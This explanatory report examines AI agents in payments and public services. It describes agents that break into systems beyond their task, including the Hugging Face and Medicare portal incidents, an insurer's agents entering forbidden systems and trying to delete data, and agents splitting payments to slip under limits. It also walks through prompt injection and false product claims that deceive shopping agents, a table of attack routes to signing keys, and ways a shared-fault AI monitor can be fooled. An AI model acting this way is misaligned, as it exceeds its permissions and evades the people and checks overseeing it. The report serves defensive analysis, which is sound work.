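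The false claim about stock is the hardest of the three to defend against because it contains no instruction for the model to reject. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23% to 73%, and the more expensive models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim 41% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted it only 1% of the time, often because it checked with the merchant or suggested another product, so a model can learn to resist. But the study did not test human shoppers, and some people would also believe a shop that said a product had been discontinued.

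Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant found the strongest version of the claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials, compared with none of twelve when the claim was removed from the page. A shopping agent gets most of its information from pages it fetches, so a filter that works only on pasted text gives it very little protection.

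AP2 relies on fixed code to limit what a deceived agent can do, but that code can only enforce limits that someone has set. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for customers who are present at checkout left the limits blank. They applied limits to the corrupted baskets that 27 models had produced. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. Neither stopped the 597 baskets with an unrequested extra, because the total had not changed. Comparing each basket with the listing the shopper had seen would catch these extras.

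The payment methods leaked because of the same kind of gap that allowed the Instagram takeovers. The wallet let the agent specify which account to use, and the agent took the account name from a stranger's text. If the wallet returned only the logged-in user's payment methods, the merchant could not choose a victim. Louck and colleagues reported the leak to AP2's vendor, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and was still working on a fix when they published.

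### From a bad decision to a lost payment

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) traces how such a failure could spread through the rest of a payment system. The survey mainly covers agents that trade and pay on blockchains. Suppose an attacker gives a digital token a name that contains an instruction. An agent reads the name while checking the market and decides to buy. Its wallet, which holds the signing key, signs the order, and the blockchain settles it irreversibly. The wallet and the blockchain may both work correctly and still complete the purchase, because neither checks why the agent wanted the token. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, on blockchain payments between agents, call the general problem misuse under valid authorisation.

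Mao and colleagues looked for cases where a failure in one part of the system could bypass another part's defences and cause harm there. They describe 12 such routes and list the works that support each. They count a work as direct evidence if it documents an incident, a working demonstration or an experiment.

| Route | What goes wrong | Works listed as direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Planted text leads the agent to sign a payment | 3 |
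| Tool to reasoning | False data leads to a bad decision | 3 |
| Tool to transaction | A tool alters the payment after a sound decision | 3 |
| Supply chain to all layers | A tampered plug-in silently changes transactions | 2 |
| Agent to market | Another agent exploits the model's biases in a negotiation | 2 |
| Price feed to portfolio | Small false prices gradually distort the agent's holdings | 2 |
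| Collusion to escrow | Corrupt evaluators release money held until a job is done | 2 |
| Prompt to key | Planted text gets past the protection around the signing key | 1 |
| Negotiation to compliance | Payments split into small amounts avoid reporting rules | 1 |
| Identity to market | Sybil identities win trust and manipulate a market | 1 |
| Model to authorisation | A hidden flaw in the model defeats a spending limit | 1 |
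| Regulation to market | A gap in the rules lets criminals launder money | 1 |

Mao and colleagues call three routes more speculative: collusion to escrow, model to authorisation, and regulation to market. Prompt to key, negotiation to compliance, and identity to market also seem to warrant caution, because their list gives only one direct source for each. Both sources for collusion come from designers of escrow systems, so they are better evidence that such systems exist than that anyone has stolen from one this way. A single work, by Acharya, supports three of the routes, including prompt to key.

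Mao and colleagues consider the most immediate routes to be those in which planted text, false data or a bad tool leads straight to a payment. The best-supported routes are among these, and the AP2 experiments add evidence for planted text. The path from a deceived agent to a stolen signing key is much less certain, although it would do more damage because a thief with the key no longer needs the agent.

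### If the model only advises

One response to all these attacks is to let a model advise but leave the decision to fixed code. David C recommends safeguards outside the model, and Mao and colleagues want to keep an agent's reasoning away from the keys. The separate layers that Davidovic and Tourpe propose for payments follow the same principle.

The principle fails if the model supplies the facts the code relies on. Suppose a model reads a payslip and records "income confirmed", and a fixed rule then approves every loan with that entry. Text hidden in the payslip can still get the loan approved. The rule has to use information the applicant can't write, such as a record from the employer or the address already on an account. Louck and colleagues designed their defence this way, taking the permitted quantity from the shopper's signed request and the price from a copy of the listing saved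 when the shopper saw it.

Fixed code can also be wrong, and Meta attributed the failure on Instagram to such code. But engineers can correct a faulty rule once, whereas a model that resists an attack may still fail on the next attempt. The premium version of Google's assistant identified the false product claim as an attack in one trial but followed it in 11 of the other 12 trials on the same page.

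Strict rules inconvenience shoppers only a little. Louck and colleagues' defence cannot tell whether a claim about stock is true, so it asks the shopper to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. It flagged all 68 baskets that the false claim had corrupted. In a test with 24 honest requests for premium products, it also interrupted all 16 shoppers who had set no budget, but none of the eight who had set one. People who see too many of these questions may start approving them without reading, but they can avoid most of them by stating a budget.

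Account recovery is harder because the rule rejects many of the people who need recovery. An owner who has lost access to an old work mailbox can't receive a link there. Meta's figures may include some of these owners. In its letter, Meta calls the count an upper bound because some accounts "may have been accessed legitimately by account owners". Those owners apparently got back in through the same gap as the thieves, and the corrected check would reject them.

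The rule can even favour someone who has already stolen an account, because the thief can replace the owner's email address on file with their own. In NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), state attorneys general reported that complaints about stolen accounts had risen by 740% in Vermont and 330% in North Carolina between 2022 and 2023. These figures don't show how many owners failed to get their accounts back, but victims quoted in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026) said they had no way to reach a human. Meta could accept an address that had been on the account for a year before a recent change. That would help many of these owners, but it could also let in a former partner who once shared the account.

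Letting the assistant make exceptions would reopen the gap, because thieves would claim to qualify for them. An exception needs other evidence, such as a passkey or a device the owner has used for years. The assistant can explain what is needed, collect it and pass doubtful cases to staff. It can also safely request extra checks, provided it can never waive one. Staff can be fooled too, as the threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security, so they need the same rules about what counts as proof.

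The cost of having people review cases depends heavily on scale. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 1% of them lose access to their email each year, and other evidence settles four cases in five. That leaves 2,000 cases, which at an hour each would take little more than one full-time employee. On the same assumptions, a service with a billion users would need more than 1,000 employees, which helps explain why a company like Meta would want software to do the work. A bank has less excuse, since a customer locked out of her account may be unable to pay her rent.

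## What happens when agents act faster than people can check?

A bank employee can take an hour to check a customer's request to regain access to her account, but an instant payment settles in seconds. The people who could stop a fraudulent payment usually learn of it afterwards. Somebody has to notice it, decide that it is wrong and ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left, which takes minutes at best and often days. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank collected their money in the Philippines five days after the first alarm, and Meta took more than six weeks to notice the Instagram takeovers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July 2026, 12 days after the core of the attack began, that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

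Thieves have always had some time before anyone notices a theft, but an agent can make far more payments in that time than a person can.

### When a payment becomes final

Settlement finality means a landlord's bank can let him spend the rent at once, because nobody can take it back. It also protects banks from one another's failures. Without finality, if the tenant's bank collapsed on Monday morning, its administrators might demand back Sunday night's rent and every other payment the bank had recently sent, even though the receiving banks would already have passed that money on. The European Union's 1998 Settlement Finality Directive prevents this for payments that a protected system accepted before the failure. Davidovic and Tourpe list the lack of legal finality as a risk in itself for some blockchain payments, whose users could face reversals or get caught up in an insolvency.

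Making every payment reversible would also make a different kind of theft easier. For example, a buyer could drive away in a car and then cancel the payment.

Once a transfer is final, the payment system cannot undo it, but the money still does not rightfully belong to the thief. The victim can sue, and her bank can request a recall, which asks the receiving bank to send the money back in a new payment. A recall works only if the receiving bank agrees and the money is still in the account. If an agent forwards the money to a second bank within seconds, and then to a third, the victim's bank has to trace and try to recover it through each bank in turn.

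The FBI's recovery team helped freeze about 58% of the money at stake in the business email frauds it handled in 2025. The share for instant payments is probably lower, because a thief can move the money on as quickly as it arrived.

Payment systems limit the size of a single payment, but the limits are too high to contain theft by an agent that takes $900 at a time. At the end of 2025, FedNow allowed payments of up to $10 million and Britain's Faster Payments system up to £1 million, although many banks set lower limits for their own customers.

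### How speed multiplies a loss

A simple formula gives the money at risk before any recovery:

loss = payments per minute × average value × minutes until stopped.

In an invented case, thieves control 200 bank accounts and run one agent on each. Every agent sends one $900 payment a minute until the bank stops them after 45 minutes. By then they have moved $8.1 million in 9,000 payments. Twenty people each making six $900 payments an hour would move $81,000 in 90 payments over the same period. The agents move a hundred times as much because there are ten times as many of them and each works ten times as fast.

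By the same formula, each extra minute of delay costs the bank $1,800 with the human thieves and $180,000 with the agents. To limit the agents to the $81,000 that the people stole, the bank would have to stop them within 27 seconds, which is barely enough time to phone one customer. Recovering 58% of the money the agents stole would still leave a loss of about $3.4 million.

A cap on each account limits the daily loss to the number of accounts multiplied by the cap, however fast the agents act. If no account can send more than $2,000 a day, each agent can make two $900 payments, because a third would exceed the cap. The agents take a total of $360,000 from the 200 accounts within two minutes, and acting faster wouldn't increase that total.

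Banks can set a tighter cap on payments to new payees, meaning people or companies that the account has never paid before. A cap of $500 a day for all new payees together would limit losses across 200 accounts to $100,000 a day. A cap of $500 for each new payee is weaker, because an agent can add ten payees to one account and send $5,000.

The table applies several controls to the same invented attack, assuming that all the payees are new.

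| Control | Loss after 45 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | $8.1 million |
| Staff must approve any payment above $1,000 | $8.1 million |
| Software stops every agent after five minutes | $900,000 |
| Each account can send six payments an hour | About $810,000 |
| Each account can send $2,000 a day | $360,000 |
| Each account can send $500 a day to all new payees together | $100,000 |
| The bank holds payments to new payees for four hours and cancels them in time | Nothing |

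Slowing the agents to human speed still leaves ten times the loss that the 20 people caused, because there are ten times as many agents as there were people. Caps have a similar weakness, since a gang with 2,000 accounts could take ten times as much as one with 200. A daily cap also resets every morning, so if nobody noticed for ten days and the accounts held enough money, the $360,000 loss would grow to $3.6 million. But the bank would then have days instead of seconds to catch the thieves, which is a pace its staff can work at.

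Caps also obstruct honest customers. A tenant who owes a $3,000 deposit would have to ask her bank to raise a $2,000 limit. A thief in control of her account could make the same request, so the bank needs to require stronger evidence than a password or impose a waiting period before the new limit takes effect. A company that pays wages to hundreds of people needs a much higher cap, which makes its account a better target.

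### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, suffered a loss of this kind in 2012 from ordinary trading software. On 1 August, orders for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange triggered a known defect in Knight's order-routing software. The software stopped registering when orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent more than 4 million orders, or nearly 90,000 a minute, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a University of New South Wales page that reproduces the regulator's account.

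The US SEC, which regulates stock markets, found that Knight had traded more than 397 million shares and acquired several billion dollars in unwanted positions. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or just over $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. The formula doesn't fit this loss exactly because Knight, unlike a bank customer whose money goes to a thief, received shares it could sell again. Its loss therefore depended on prices as well as on speed.

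Knight's staff could have known about the problem before any of this happened. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that identified an error in the order program. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, as the SEC acknowledged, but they contained the information the staff needed. Nobody acted on them that day, so the early detection saved no time.

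Knight also had preset limits on how much of its capital it could put at risk, and a tool that monitored them. But the tool wasn't connected to the software that entered orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop the trading, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Orders kept going out while technicians looked for the cause. A bank would have the same problem if it checked its payment caps in an hourly report instead of before each payment. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes among the lessons of the case that a firm needs controls that halt a system when it starts behaving abnormally.

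Knight's software kept making the same mistake and was not designed to deceive anyone, so a simple comparison of orders sent with orders received would have exposed the error within seconds. Agents that vary payment amounts and payees would look much more like ordinary customers, so a bank could take longer to notice a problem.

### Why people can't watch every agent

Regulators have begun to accept that human supervision will not keep up with agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, called it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, in its June 2026 consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Staff may not know that an agent has departed from what the institution intended, or may find out too late to intervene, and the agent's actions can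 be difficult or impossible to put right.

Even a single task can be hard to check. The Board noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. If, for illustration, a task has 300 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, there is a 26% chance of at least one error, assuming errors are independent. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need two and a half hours, so the agent would no longer save much work.

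The Board also warned against assuming that oversight is effective just because a human is involved. Overseers need the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on clearing a queue of payments has the authority to stop one but a financial reason not to. The Board suggested that institutions look for "rubber-stamping", where staff approve everything an agent recommends. A high approval rate can also mean that the agent is usually right, so here too a bank would have to plant bad requests to see whether staff reject them.

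The Board described several forms of oversight. In one, a person approves every decision, which the Board considered suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. In others, people intervene only when the software reports low confidence, or they set the limits within which an agent may act. Customers may also have a right to appeal, which can correct a wrongly refused loan but does little for someone whose payment has already settled.

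People can keep up more easily if they approve rules instead of individual payments. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank from the consultation where an agent proposes card fraud rules and the fraud team reviews each one before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. Other measures may have contributed, so the fall is weak evidence that the agent helped. But the division of labour makes sense, because an analyst can spend an afternoon on a rule that software then applies to millions of payments, in milliseconds each.

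The Board published its final version on 15 October. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), this version strengthened the advice on agents, calling for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The June draft had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, so the change was mainly one of emphasis. The stronger advice still does not solve the practical problem that people cannot check actions as fast as agents take them.

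The Board also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", explaining that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This was sensible, because an employee authorized to approve payments of up to $1,000 will usually understand that splitting a $5,000 payment into five parts defeats the purpose of the limit, while an agent may split the payment to get it through.

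DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains that the practices are voluntary. DIGIT's final report also includes a case study of a large life insurer, which found during testing that it could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before the agents went live, so its staff had time to study what had gone wrong.

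### Approvals and delays

Suppose a bank wanted a person to approve every payment in the invented attack, and each approval took two minutes. With 200 payments arriving every minute, the bank would need 400 reviewers. If it reviewed only the largest 1%, it would need four. This reduction makes approval thresholds attractive. The Board's June consultation suggested human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value.

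As the table shows, a $1,000 threshold does not catch payments of $900. A thief who knows the threshold will stay below it, and one who doesn't can find it by trying different amounts. Reviewers are more useful if the bank also sends them payments that take an account above a running total, go to a new payee or follow a sudden change in the pace of payments. The Board's phrase "risk-based triggers" is broad enough to include all of these.

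A delay gives the bank time without requiring a person to look at every payment. If the bank holds a payment to a new payee for four hours, anyone who raises the alarm within that time can save all the money. The customer's own bank has to hold the payment before sending it to FedNow, because FedNow rejects transactions that exceed its time limit. A tenant's first rent payment to a new landlord would arrive late, but later ones would be instant.

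An agent can wait with almost no effort, so a thief could use one to add a payee, send a dollar, and take the rest of the money a week later. The bank should count a payee as new until the account has a longer history of paying it, or hold any payment much larger than those before it. A delay is also useless if nobody checks the payment before it ends. The customer is the obvious person to ask, but she may confirm the payment if a scammer has already persuaded her that it is necessary.

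Delays can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the fraud. Davidovic and Tourpe, citing the Bank of England, warn that a pause for human approval could increase liquidity risk, the risk of not having cash when it is due. A company might expect $5 million at ten o'clock and plan to pay its suppliers with it at noon. If the payment sits in an approval queue until three, the company has to borrow or pay late, and its suppliers may then run short too. Davidovic and Tourpe add that delays can weaken hedging strategies, which firms use to offset the risk of price changes. A firm that buys foreign currency to match an incoming payment is exposed to the exchange rate for as long as that payment is late.

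This drawback is greatest for approval thresholds, because they delay the largest payments, which other firms are most likely to depend on. A four-hour hold on a household's first payment to a plumber is much less likely to leave anyone short of cash. Companies could prevent some shortages by submitting large payments for approval the day before they are due, but this would not help with payments that an agent decides to make on the spot.

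### Emergency stops

An emergency stop, often called a kill switch, blocks further payments but does not reverse those that have settled. Davidovic and Tourpe argue that this finality makes kill switches necessary, since a payment can only be reliably stopped before it happens. Stock markets already use them for automated trading, but there a regulated broker controls the software and everyone knows who is responsible for switching it off.

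Agents that make payments may have no single off switch. A shopper might use one company's agent, another company's digital wallet and an account at a bank. The bank can cancel the agent's access to the account, but the agent may still pay with a card from another provider. The agent's maker could stop it everywhere, but may not know that the bank has seen anything wrong.

A switch that could stop everything at once would create dangers of its own. Davidovic and Tourpe list three: it could become a single point of failure, give attackers a new target, and let someone shut down a service by triggering it without permission or by starting a chain of stops. In such a chain, one bank's stop might delay payments that another bank was expecting, and the second bank's software might treat the delay as a sign of attack and stop payments too. Freezing every payment at a large bank could also frighten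 depositors into withdrawing their money.

They recommend spreading control across the payment system, responding in stages and limiting each stop to as small a part of the system as possible. A bank might first lower one agent's spending limit, then block new payees, then suspend the agent's access and finally freeze the account. The Board's consultation also described kill switches that gradually return work from software to people instead of shutting the system down completely.

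The bank has to decide which of these steps software may take alone. If each minute costs $180,000, waiting ten minutes for a manager costs $1.8 million. Mistakenly suspending one customer's agent for an hour costs very little by comparison, and a person can reverse it. It therefore makes sense to let software trigger the narrow stops and have people decide on any that would affect thousands of customers.

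### AI that monitors AI

If people can't monitor agents in real time, other software has to do it. The Board accepted that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or carried out by AI, but said that institutions and individuals remain accountable. An AI monitor can read every payment and the reasoning behind it within seconds, but it can also raise too many alarms. If it checked a million honest payments a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to review each day. At five minutes each, this would take more than ten full-time employees.

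More seriously, the monitor may share the agent's faults. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of bad payments in the bank's tests. If it did as well in the invented attack, it would let through $405,000 of the $8.1 million. But planted text may have misled the agents into sending the money, and it could mislead the monitor too if the monitor reads it. If the monitor then missed half of the payments, it would let through $4.05 million. The bank therefore has to test the monitor on payments that agents get wrong, because a general test can greatly overstate how well it works.

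In Louck and colleagues' tests of shopping agents, the false claim about stock misled every Google model tested, which suggests that related models share faults. A monitor from another maker may help, since Claude Opus 5 almost always resisted the claim, although GPT-5.5 often accepted it. The tests used models as buyers, and a model whose only job is to look for deception might be harder to mislead.

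A monitor, like a second human approver, is more independent of the agent if it uses different information. A monitor that sees only the amounts, payees and timing of payments can't be misled by the text that misled the agent, because it never reads it. It would miss a single payment of an ordinary size to the wrong person, which a monitor that reads the invoice might catch. A bank could run both and let either one hold a payment. Neither should be able to release a payment that the other has held, because a thief would then have to deceive only one of them.

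## Where are governments exposed?

Impersonators can exploit a government when it pays out money, when it asks for the public's views, and when its officials give instructions that people follow because of who is speaking. A government office often can't turn away someone it doubts, as a bank can, because people who qualify for a benefit have a legal right to it and almost anyone may comment on a proposed rule.

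### Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

The most expensive example is US unemployment benefit fraud between April 2020 and May 2023, which required no AI agents. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that this fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all the unemployment benefits states paid in that period. Impersonation accounts for only part of the total, because the estimate also includes other fraud, such as people claiming under their own names while they had jobs.

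In March 2020 Congress created an emergency programme for self-employed people and others whose wages states could not check against employer records. Applicants at first certified their own eligibility, and Congress did not require documents proving past work until December. Until then, a thief with a stolen name and Social Security number could often pass as a freelancer who had lost work.

States also failed to compare claims with one another. The Labor Department's inspector general found one Social Security number on claims in 40 states, 29 of which paid. Each state could enforce a limit of one benefit per person and still pay someone who was collecting from 28 other states.

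### Students who do not exist

Federal student aid has a similar weakness. Community colleges admit nearly everyone who applies, and nobody meets a student who takes only online classes. Scammers target any aid left after tuition, which the college pays to the student for living costs. *Ghost Students*, a US government oversight page, defines ghost students as aliases or stolen identities that scammers and their bots use to gain admission solely for the aid.

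Someone once had to spend weeks doing a fake student's coursework. Colin McDonald, an assistant attorney general, said that fraudsters now use AI to complete applications and coursework, and that some even create the appearance of a student in an online classroom (Money Talks News, *‘Operation Ghostbusters’*, 2026). It is unclear from his description whether agents do all this alone or people direct each step.

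The best-known figures come from California, where community colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and losses of more than $11 million, according to SC Media's summary of an Associated Press report. Hayes (2026), in *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid*, put the fraudulent share at nearly a third of applications and the loss at $13 million in state and federal money. Both loss figures work out to about $10 per fraudulent application, so the great majority must have earned the thieves nothing.

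Patient fraudsters earn far more from each identity. A Detroit man who pleaded guilty in a $16 million scheme had used more than 1,000 fake students over a decade, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That is up to $16,000 per student, and much of the scheme must have predated useful AI agents. With cheap automation, a thief can instead profit by sending an enormous number of applications, even if only a few succeed.

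The false applications do harm even when they fail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some professors found almost no real people in their classes, while students could not get into courses they needed to graduate. People whose identities had been stolen spent months calling colleges and loan companies to clear debts they never took on.

In June 2025 the Education Department said identity theft had reached a level that "imperils the federal student aid program". It temporarily required first-time applicants for the summer term, about 125,000 borrowers, to show their college a government-issued ID. That December it announced new controls had blocked more than $1 billion in attempted fraud since January, according to Diya TV.

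The $1 billion is much larger than the fraud investigators have established. An official in the department's inspector general's office told ABC News that the government had uncovered more than $350 million in ghost-student fraud over five years, according to The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid*. The official stressed that this figure covered only known fraud, so the true loss is probably higher. But a total for blocked fraud can be too high, because a genuine student who can't produce the right document may look the same in the records as a thief who gave up. The department could test the $1 billion figure by tracing a random sample of the people it turned away.

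The Justice Department announced the first indictments in Operation Ghostbusters, a national investigation, on 29 October 2026. McDonald said that 40 cases were open and that losses since 2021 could reach several hundred million dollars. Officials had charged five people and uncovered more than 830,000 fake student accounts, according to KFBK News Radio's *DOJ’s ‘Operation Ghostbusters’ Takes Aim At Massive Student Aid Scam* (2026).

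Given those numbers, prosecution alone probably won't reduce the volume much. A month later, O'Connor and McWhinney (2026) reported in *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* that a college district near San Diego had moved some online classes into classrooms because of a suspected fraud ring.

### How volume weakens a check

A check can let through a rising share of impostors without becoming any less accurate. Suppose a college's identity check passes 99% of genuine applicants and 5% of false ones. If a fraction f of all applicants are false, the false share of those who pass is

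0.05f ÷ [0.05f + 0.99(1 − f)].

The formula divides the number of false applicants who pass by the total number of applicants who pass. In the table, the number of genuine applicants stays at 10,000 and only the number of false applicants changes.

| False share of applicants | False applicants | False applicants who pass | Genuine applicants who pass | False share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
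| 1% | 101 | 5 | 9,900 | 0.05% |
| One third, as in California | 5,000 | 250 | 9,900 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 500 | 9,900 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 9,900 | 31% |

If a college's identity check passes one in 20 false applicants, and 1% of all applicants are false, then about one in 2,000 of those who pass is false, and the college could reasonably trust its list. If 90% of applicants are false, nearly a third of those who pass are false. To get back to one in 2,000, the college would need a check that passes only about one false applicant in 18,000.

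Thieves usually improve their chances by making better fakes, which takes skill, but here they only have to send more of them, which software that fills in forms makes easy. A college that tests its check every year on the same sample of forged documents would get the same 5% each time and see no reason to worry, even if more fakes were getting through.

A large number of false applications also makes it harder to find the genuine people whom the check refuses. In every row of the table, the check turns away 100 real students. When 1% of applications are false, these students make up about half of all refusals, so staff who review refusals will find them quickly. When 90% are false, they are 100 of 85,600 refusals. An agent can write an appeal as easily as an application, so the false applicants could appeal too. If every refused applicant appealed and each appeal took ten minutes to review,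 about eight full-time employees would need a year to find the 100 students, and the term would be over by then.

### Stricter checks and the people they refuse

The obvious response is to add a second check. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it turns away another 99 genuine students, however many applicants are fake. It stops about five more fakes when 1% of applicants are fake, and 4,275 more when 90% are. If each fake would have collected $5,000, the second check saves about $240 for each additional genuine student it refuses at the 1% share, and $216,000 at the 90% share.

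So a check that would be unreasonable in a quiet year can be justified during an attack, and agencies should be willing to relax it afterwards. But the estimate for the attack is optimistic, because a thief with enough stolen details to pass one document check may well pass the next. Real students may also fail both checks for a single reason, such as a recent change of name, but failing either one is enough to lose their aid.

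A hurried response to suspected fraud can harm honest claimants. California's unemployment office was too lax for most of 2020, then stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims at the end of the year because it suspected fraud. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 of them, more than half, were legitimate. Those claimants had lost their jobs in the pandemic and had to wait for money the state owed them.

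The new checks on student aid seem to have done less harm, but Zinshteyn (2026), in *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later*, reported that updated federal fraud protections delayed notices to students by several weeks. Students who don't know how much aid they will get may have to choose a college without that information, or not enrol. Moving online classes into classrooms is a strong defence against software, but it excludes some of the people those classes were meant for, such as parents and night-shift workers.

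Lax identity checks also shut out real students when fake ones fill the classes. A fair comparison of strict and lax checks would count the students who lose a place or a payment under each policy, as well as the money saved. Agencies publish the savings far more often than the number of students who lose out.

### Counting the public's comments

US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

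Both sides were responsible. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal. It hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, but most of the firms copied or invented people's consent, often using real people's names without their knowledge. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used simple software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

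The companies' campaign mostly impersonated real people, while the student created Sybil identities. Impersonation does more harm to individuals, because it puts opinions on the public record under their names. It is also easier to uncover, because an investigator can ask the supposed authors, as the attorney general's staff did.

Officials could spot many of these comments because they repeated the same sentences, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, had an early model write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. Volunteers who tried to separate them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency, which removed them.

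The clearest recent case of suspected misuse comes from California. In 2025 opponents of proposed rules to reduce pollution from gas heaters sent the Los Angeles region's air regulator more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning, the Los Angeles Times reported. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the apparent authors, at least three said they had not written to it. The regulator's board rejected the proposed rules.

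Three denials justify an investigation, but they don't establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the board may have had other reasons for its vote. A comment also isn't false just because AI wrote it. Someone who asks a chatbot to put her complaint into good English and then sends it has given her own opinion. The regulator needed to know whether each person had agreed to the message, and it couldn't learn that by analyzing the wording.

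Governments can also blame AI on little evidence. When Australian ministers proposed tighter freedom-of-information rules in 2025, they said that the country's online safety regulator had received 600 requests from a single entity in three months, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that AI let one person disrupt an agency. Startup Daily found that the requests had come through an online tool that helps people request documents mentioning their own names or social media accounts. The government seems to have mistaken many applicants for one because they used the same software. Sybil identities cause the opposite mistake, by making one actor look like many.

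Stricter identity checks are harder to justify for public comments than for payments. A worker who reports that her employer breaks safety rules might comment only if she can stay anonymous. Agencies also have a better remedy, which is to weigh the arguments and evidence in comments, as they are supposed to, rather than count them like votes. If a million comments make the same point, the agency has to answer it only once. Fake comments do the most damage when officials use the number of comments to gauge public opinion, which a properly sampled survey would measure better.

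But an agency still has to read every comment to find the arguments. Ten thousand comments that each contain a different invented study would take much longer to answer than ten million copies of one letter. There are no well-documented cases of this yet, although current models could easily write such comments.

### Borrowed authority

People who imitate an official can misuse the government's authority without breaking into its computers. In June 2025 someone used AI to copy the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable obtained by the Washington Post, the impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal, contacted at least five people (three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress) and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department thought the impostor was probably trying to get information or access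 to accounts. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsophisticated and had failed.

The table compares this case with four other well-known ones. People appear to have run all five, using AI only for the voice or the face.

| Official imitated | Method | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| US President Joe Biden, January 2024 | Recorded calls telling thousands of New Hampshire voters to stay home for a primary | Voters heard the message; nobody has shown an effect on turnout |
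| Former Ukrainian foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba, September 2024 | Live video call with US senator Ben Cardin | A conversation, until odd political questions made Cardin suspicious |
| Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto, February 2025 | Phone calls asking business leaders for money to free kidnapped journalists | One businessman sent nearly €1 million, which police later froze |
| White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, spring 2025 | Calls and messages to politicians and executives | Some people replied; press reports described no payment |
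| Marco Rubio, June 2025 | Signal messages and voicemails | None, according to US officials |

A convincing voice was not enough in most of these cases, because politicians and their staff know one another and noticed when a request was out of character. The Italian scam succeeded with a private citizen who was told that the matter was secret and urgent, and that the central bank would repay him. He had no ordinary dealings with the minister, so he could not judge whether the request was unusual. Most people are in the same position when they get a call from a tax office or the police.

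Five famous cases can't show how often such scams work, because successful ones are less likely to become public. An official who gives an impostor confidential information may never find out, or may prefer not to disclose it.

Signal lets people choose the name that others see, so the Rubio impostor didn't have to defeat an identity check. Officials make such scams easier when they do government business on personal phones and consumer apps, because messages from unfamiliar accounts then look normal. Listeners are poor at recognising fake voices, so a ministry can protect people better by announcing that it never asks for money by phone, and by answering its published number when someone calls to check, than by asking the public to detect fakes.

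### The Medicare portal

The most prominent government incident of 2026 involved an AI agent but no impersonation. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawn from documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

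The agent obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details. Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information or of a wider breach, but investigations were continuing (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

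The portal was open to the public and the agent used no account or password, so it did not need to pose as a patient, a doctor or an official. Better identity proofing would not have stopped it. This is a case of an agent breaking rules while carrying out an ordinary task.

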